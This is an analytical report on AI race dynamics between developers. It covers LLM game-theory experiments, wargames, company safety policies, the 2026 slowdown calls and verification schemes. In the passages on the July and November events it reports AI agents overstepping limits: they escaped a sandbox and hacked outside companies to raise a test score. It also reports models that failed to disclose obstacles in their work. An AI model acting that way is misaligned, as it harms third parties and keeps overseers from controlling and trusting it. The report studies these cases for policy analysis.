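Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, though the points for each choice also changed with that number.

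### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts in words

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision. Each story has the structure of a simple game, and the model chooses once, without talking to the other side.

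Across all the stories, models chose the action that was best for the two sides together 61% of the time, but they chose it less often in the two games most relevant here.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

On average, models chose the harmful action in 53% of prisoner's dilemmas and 43% of stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory predicts for a trusting player, usually cooperating in the stag hunt and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 instead cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt.

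The stories seem to encourage cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding the payoffs to the full story also made models choose the socially best option about 11 percentage points less often. A model that cooperates in a realistic account of an arms race may therefore cooperate less when an adviser presents the same decision as a table of payoffs.

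In a separate test with six models, the share of socially best choices rose by 31 percentage points when both sides were told that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In games of chicken, letting sides exchange messages increased mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, because models often went straight ahead after hearing that the other side would swerve.

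### When everyone bears the loss

A setback in the online race hurts only the player who has it, so a safe player is not harmed by a rival's mistakes. This gives players a reason for caution that the real race would not, because in the argument about AI catastrophe, a reckless developer's mistake kills the careful developer too.

Han and colleagues removed this protection by letting an unsafe team's setback wipe out its safe rival's earnings too. When the prize was close, this made almost no difference because a safe team that had lost the race had few earnings to lose. When the prize was distant, unsafe play became slightly more common. In the earlier example, the risk at which matching teams can displace unsafe ones rises from 25% to 50% when the loss is fully shared.

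A similar change to the online race raises the trust threshold. The table gives the threshold in each case, assuming that each player sticks to one choice throughout and that a setback is equally likely whether one or both play unsafe.

| Who loses in a setback | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe winner loses its points | 68% | 3% |
| Both players lose their points | 71% | 12% |
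| Both lose their points and 200 more | 16% | 3% |

The last row reflects another difference from the real race. Players in the online game can lose only what they have earned, whereas developers would lose far more than the prize if the race led to extinction. As in RAND's model, a larger shared loss lowers the trust threshold, but a developer still has no reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to race.

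The experiments therefore cannot show how often real developers would race. The tendency to match a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to real developers, since it does not depend on who is harmed by a setback. But nobody has yet shown that the tendency persists when a mistake would ruin both sides.

### Experts around a table

The game Intelligence Rising comes closer to modeling a race that everyone can lose. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. They choose policies and research projects, some in secret, as AI advances over several simulated years. If teams deploy the most advanced kind of AI, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether each system is safe. A single unsafe system makes the ending bad for everyone.

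In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of these included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In almost every game, the facilitator offered teams the chance to delay deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves.

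Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman feared. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

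These results depend heavily on the people who ran the games. The three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, judged the outcomes of players' moves and co-wrote the review, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A typical session lasted four or five hours, so players near the end had little reason to fear later punishment, and a dramatic finish had no real-life consequences for them. Most of the groups included people who knew the dangers of AI well, but that knowledge did not lead any team to wait.

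## What AI developers have said and done under competition

The people who run AI companies have faced choices similar to those of the players in the game Intelligence Rising, but with fortunes at stake and, if their own warnings are right, everyone's lives. Their emails, safety policies and releases are therefore a better test of the race argument than the game is, although they wrote many of the documents with an audience in mind.

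### Rivals founded on distrust

Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI as an alternative to Google. In May 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Musk feared that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to emails that Tom's Hardware quoted from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

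Altman thought there was almost no chance that everyone else would hold back, and Musk thought that losing to DeepMind would be a disaster. In a stag hunt, beliefs like these make racing the better choice. In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and asked for a high sense of urgency. Overestimating rivals may be prudent for one company, but if every company does it, the front runner will think its lead is shorter than it is. In the 2013 race model, a leader with a shorter lead chooses less safety.

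In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, argued that publishing everything could be dangerous. If AI progress suddenly accelerated and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI. Elon Musk, another co-founder, agreed, replying "Yup".

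Altman had wanted a nonprofit to own the technology and safety to be "a first-class requirement". But OpenAI had to compete for staff from the day it launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team. The founders soon raised everyone's pay by $100,000.

These private emails are better evidence of motive than later testimony. In April 2026, Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, so describing that mission dramatically helped his case. The emails may be slanted too, since Altman wanted Musk's support and had a reason to mention dangers Musk already feared. But Musk also complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" in an exchange about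 salaries, where he had little to gain by exaggerating.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about safety and OpenAI's direction. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described the founders' dilemma without mentioning OpenAI. He wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so they looked for a "middle way". Amodei was writing years after the founding, and he has a stake in how people see Anthropic.

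Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. By then, he was accusing OpenAI of becoming a closed company that worked for Microsoft's profit.

Fear of one company had therefore helped to create a second, and dissatisfaction with the second helped to create two more. The founders probably also wanted money, influence and interesting work, and might have started companies even if they had feared no rival. Either way, each of them responded to a competitor they distrusted by adding another, and in the race models an additional competitor usually increases the danger.

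### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its most dangerous models need. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..."

The framework sets conditions for weakening safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a system. It must then judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said the requirement to stay more protective was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

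This requirement would prevent the ratchet in the 2013 model between two developers that both followed OpenAI's rule. Neither could undercut the other, because each would have to remain more careful than the other. But a third developer without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safety levels. If all three started at a safety level of 0.8 and the third dropped to 0.3, the other two could drop to just above 0.3, as long as they judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

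That judgement is easier to defend for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps criminals to build a weapon, a second model with the same flaw may add little danger, because the criminals can use the first. But if the danger is that an AI escapes its developer's control, a rival's unsafe system does nothing to make OpenAI's system safe, and each new system is another one that could escape. For that danger, OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

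Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the whole framework requires, encourages or allows. They concluded that it doesn't guarantee any particular measure for reducing risk.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

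Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, one that applied whatever other developers did. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. According to wording quoted by PC Gamer, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause when it completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore lists measures Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do, and more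 ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up an unconditional promise because of what rivals might do, before any rival had exploited a pause. Fear works the same way in the models of distrust, where a developer abandons restraint because it expects to be the only one holding back.

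Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite besides competition. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) reported that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The government had also become less interested in safety rules. Some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. For example, a RAND report had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". A company might reasonably withdraw a promise it could not keep, even if it had no rivals.

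Competition was more prominent in statements to the press. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

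The current policy contains new promises that depend on rivals. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
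| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is a plan to spend a lead on safety. The second is to hold back when Anthropic has good evidence that the others are doing so, as a player in a stag hunt would. Neither covers the situation in the race argument, a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But a rival cannot count on these pauses, because Anthropic has promised only to consider them.

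The withdrawal could also make rivals less willing to believe the promises that remain. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. But a conditional promise can be more believable than an unconditional one. In a stag hunt, a developer has no reason to break a promise to hold back as long as others do, but keeping a promise to pause while others race would go against its own interests.

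### Less time for testing

The race argument also predicts that developers will skimp on safety work. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Shorter reviews don't necessarily mean less testing, because automated tests can be much faster than human testers. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases.

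Some tests cannot go faster, however. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people with dangerous biological work. Nobody cut the trial short, and Anthropic found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to its models. The revised version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. This explanation may be right, but one would also expect this timing from a company that wanted to release a model without waiting for better security.

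OpenAI's gap was more serious. Before July 2026, it monitored the training runs it considered most dangerous but not every run in which a model could use tools. It acknowledged this after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Its safeguards were therefore incomplete, but competition was not necessarily the reason. OpenAI may have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

Developers have sometimes held back models for safety reasons despite competition. OpenAI delayed an openly downloadable model in 2025 to run more safety tests, and Altman explained that the weights "can't be pulled back" after release, according to Samaa TV. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability and released a safer version in June. But neither delay shows that the company slowed the race, because it could continue development internally in the meantime.

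### The calls for a joint slowdown

The first 2026 call for a slowdown came on June 4, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, proposed a coordinated way for developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI (Quartz, 2026). They thought AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

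Anthropic did not offer to pause before other developers. It wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider discussion (quoted in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*). This is close to the race argument's claim that a developer that slows down alone only changes who causes the catastrophe.

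On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

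A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This could help in a stag hunt, because developers who know their rivals fear the danger have less reason to fear being left behind. But signing requires little sacrifice, and even a developer that meant to race could let its staff sign.

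On September 12, Amodei wrote that he now wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping build its successors. His call followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

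His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The second, common standards and speed limits for companies in democratic countries, and the third, agreements with authoritarian states, depended on others.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk also agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Hassabis backed a slowdown too, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The founders had distrusted one another for a decade, but now they publicly agreed on what they wanted. Anthropic, however, promised only to make its behaviour easier to check if acting alone, not to slow down by any stated amount.

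### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work without waiting for its rivals. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of such concerns.

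OpenAI gave more details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to look for signs of misalignment. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

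OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring continually needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If computing power limits how much of that work researchers can do, and none of this monitoring existed before, they can do only about 83% as much as they could without it (1 ÷ 1.2).

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

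OpenAI's pause counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer never slows down while its rivals continue. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause. If its agents attacked more companies, OpenAI itself would face angry victims, regulators and perhaps lawsuits. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. OpenAI's 2025 framework also required it to halt development of models with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

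As in the online race game, caution could protect OpenAI from this kind of danger whatever its rivals did. The August pause therefore shows that a company will accept weeks of delay after an embarrassing accident, but it is weaker evidence that one would accept months or years of delay to prevent a catastrophe that a rival might cause anyway.

The pause was also short. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose a quarter of that lead by stopping all its work for two weeks, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. On September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow Astra down, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was because they never knew the original release date.

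Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported the release, Pachocki's statement and the announcement.

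### The pace since September

Companies continued to release more capable models after the September call. On November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

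OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. If pacing is meant to let alignment catch up, these mixed results are little evidence that alignment is catching up.

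In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR examined a more direct measure of speed, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. From data OpenAI had published about its own models, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

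That is strong evidence that progress at one leading company sped up during 2026, but it cannot show how OpenAI responded to the September call. The speedup began months before the call, and a single average for the whole period could hide an autumn slowdown. The data also leave out Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called.

New releases also do not prove that companies ignored Amodei's call. He had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast. Companies had also trained at least part of the November models before they could have changed their plans. Outsiders could not measure any slowdown, because no company had published a schedule showing how fast it would otherwise have moved. The best-documented delay is still OpenAI's in August, which began before the call and had more to do with a security breach.

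By early December 2026, the leaders of the main American AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, but there was no public evidence that the industry as a whole had slowed.

### Dilemma, distrust or self-interest

Developers that want everyone to slow down but will not do so alone could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slowed down alone would risk defeat, but it would face the same risk in a stag hunt.

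US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply to calls for a pause is also consistent with both games. "We can't pause," he said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He described what the United States should do if China races, but left open what it should do if China stops.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that the military and commercial advantages of leading in AI would give each company and state a strong incentive to break a moratorium. This claim does describe a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is right depends on how those advantages compare with the shared danger. The argument will convince someone who thinks the danger is small, but it may not convince someone who shares Pachocki's or Coxon's fears.

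Critics suspect the companies prefer the race and are asking for rules that would help them win it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June call came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

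Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected, but he wanted the government to regulate the leading companies more aggressively and not let them design the rules, whereas Sacks feared rules that would protect those companies. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

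A developer can be sincerely afraid and still have a commercial interest in racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can want everyone to stop and still gain by racing, which is close to how Karpf describes Amodei. A leading developer also has a selfish reason to propose a joint pause, because the pause would preserve its lead.

The readings do predict different conduct, however.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Preference for the race |
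|---|---|---|---|
| **If rivals verifiably slow down** | Races, unless it fears punishment | Slows down too | Races |
| **What it needs from an agreement** | Inspections and penalties | Good evidence that others are complying | An advantage over its rivals |
| **Rules that would cost it as much as its rivals** | Supports them if they are enforceable | Supports them | Opposes them |
| **If it falls behind** | Still wants a joint slowdown | Still wants a joint slowdown | Loses interest in one |

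No company has yet had good evidence that all its main rivals had slowed down, so nobody has observed how a company would respond, which would be the most informative case. In August, Anthropic continued after OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would exploit a real pause, because OpenAI's slowdown was partial, had no known end date and could not be checked by a rival, and because Anthropic may have believed that its own models were safer.

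Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's lobbying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This is evidence against the company's sincerity if it would also reject similar audits at the federal level, but weaker evidence if it objects only to having different rules in each state. Altman has said he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards.

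Acts that require a sacrifice are more convincing than statements because a company that prefers the race has less reason to make the sacrifice. By Karpf's standard, OpenAI did better than Anthropic in September because it announced that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. A company may also have financial reasons to postpone a share sale, so a long, measurable delay in training would be better evidence.

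In a June post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued that a leading company that wants to slow self-improving AI should stop using its best model for frontier AI research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Willison, who does not want a slowdown himself, thought his rule would by definition stop the frontier from advancing. But a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, advancing the frontier and taking the lead. A company might therefore refuse Willison's terms even if it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown.

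A fairer test would be whether Anthropic keeps the promise in its own policy. The policy says that if outside evaluators give Anthropic strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, it will match their safety, even if that means delaying its own models. A company in a stag hunt would want to keep that promise, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to rewrite its policy again.

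## What could make mutual restraint hold

A remedy for the race has to change the game developers face. It can give them better evidence about their rivals, reduce the reward for winning, or penalize racing. Which of these matters most depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Assurance and enforcement

In RAND's model, holding back beats racing by qc − h on average, where q is the probability that the rival holds back, c is the shared cost and h is the gain from racing alone. If a developer that races also faces an expected penalty f (the size of the penalty times the chance of getting caught), the difference becomes qc − h + f. The trust threshold, the value of q above which holding back is the better choice, then falls from h/c to (h − f)/c. The table uses h = 2.

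| Expected penalty for racing | Trust needed if c = 3 (stag hunt) | Trust needed if c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| More than 2 | None | None |

In the stag hunt, a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does the same, even if there is no penalty for racing. It mainly needs assurance, and even a poor inspector can provide that. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its rival is holding back, which is not enough for it to hold back too. An inspector always clears a rival that is holding back but only half the time catches one that is secretly racing. If the inspector finds nothing, the developer can be 75% sure, and it holds back.

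In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection achieves nothing by itself, because a developer would race even against a rival it trusted completely. A pact becomes stable only if the expected penalty for cheating is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be greater than 2, which is the whole gain from racing alone.

Penalties also help in a stag hunt, where developers race only if they expect others to, because a large enough penalty prevents that race. A government can impose penalties on companies in its own country, but nobody can impose them on both the United States and China. Agreements between the two therefore depend more on assurance, or on what each could do to the other.

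### Checking chips and training runs

Frontier training now requires data centres that are hard to hide, so inspectors may not need the country-wide searches that Shulman and Armstrong feared in 2011. Epoch AI, a private research group with no inspection powers, could estimate the computing power and electricity supply of Huawei's site at Horinger.

Knowing that a data centre exists does not tell a rival what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out:

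1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records of the training run, so that inspectors can check that the run it describes would have produced those snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run, however many chips the country has.

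Sampling cannot find chips that a country never declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers, need no help from the suspected country. Others require it to admit inspectors or to use chips that report their location or activity.

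*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. If one layer failed, the others could still detect cheating. But engineers have yet to build some of this technology or test it against a determined opponent.

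| What a rival wants to know | How well outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Fairly well, from images and power supply |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Roughly, because of smuggling and secret production |
| Whether those chips are training a model above a size limit | Methods exist on paper, but states have not relied on them |
| Whether researchers are working on alignment or capability | Mostly by looking at the research itself |
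| Whether a finished model is aligned | No reliable method exists |

Limiting computing power limits danger only indirectly, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips. As algorithms improved, the limit would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Exceptions for alignment research would make a ban on large training runs harder to check, because inspectors would need to understand more of the research as the exceptions grew.

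### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key step for verifying promises to slow down and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators can watch models in training, so rivals could learn that a company had sped up before it released a model.

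Anthropic has started to keep its promise to admit them. On September 18, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, it gave a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, one of the targets of OpenAI's agents in July.

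Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides itself what belongs in those categories.

The effect of such redactions is visible in METR's first large study of Anthropic. A small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks from August to October (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

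Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it makes verification harder, because the details that would best show a rival how fast Anthropic is moving would also help the rival catch up.

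If rivals trust an evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, a team with access to several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace, and reveal nothing else. One evaluator, METR, seems willing to disagree with the company hosting it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

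Accenture's independence is easier to doubt. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine, and that pooled or government funding would be better. It plans to publish a proposal for government support by December 15.

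There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Under an agreement to slow down, each company would want to know that its rivals' evaluators were as strict as its own. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators too, but every company in the race would have to do so before any of them could rely on the results.

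### Sharing the prize

Developers would have less reason to race if second place were worth more. If the winner in the RAND example had to give 2 to the loser, the prizes would be 8 and 4 instead of 10 and 2, and the gain from racing alone would fall from 2 to 1. With a shared cost of 1.5, the transfer turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With a shared cost of 3, it lowers the trust threshold from 67% to 33%. Two countries that both hold back would lose nothing, because each would still expect 6.

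A windfall clause is a company's pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. It works like lower enmity in the 2013 race model. Bova and colleagues also asked whether companies would want to sign one. They found that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of circumstances, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Companies rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

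The earlier example of two bitter rivals shows why. Each pledges half the prize and considers the donation 20% as bad as a disaster. Winning is then worth 0.9 instead of 1, but losing to a safe rival is worth 0.4 instead of 0. If neither company knows its own or its rival's capability and µ = 1, both raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Despite the pledge, each company's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59.

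The result depends on how much the companies care about the causes. If they thought donated money was worthless, the pledge would halve the value of winning without making losing any better, and they would be just as reckless as before. A pledge to share profits also does nothing to reassure someone who fears a rival's power more than its wealth.

Rivals must also believe the promise. A company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might find a way out of an old contract, and courts might not be able to stop it. OpenAI's handling of a related rule gives reason for doubt. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had invested, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped such caps when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor could have reached them.

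### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

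If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would have one fewer rival and could spend more of its lead on alignment. OpenAI would also have less to fear from losing the race, because it would be part of the winning project. If every developer made a similar promise, the race would end in a joint effort.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and its founders started it because they distrusted the leading project of the time. The trigger is also hardest to recognise in a close race, where several companies may each believe they are about to finish first. OpenAI was still competing in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It could argue that no rival was clearly ahead or careful enough, and outsiders could not prove it wrong.

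### Agreements between companies

Rival companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids agreements between them to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination most useful for pacing AI development is "legally challenging" and would require government support.

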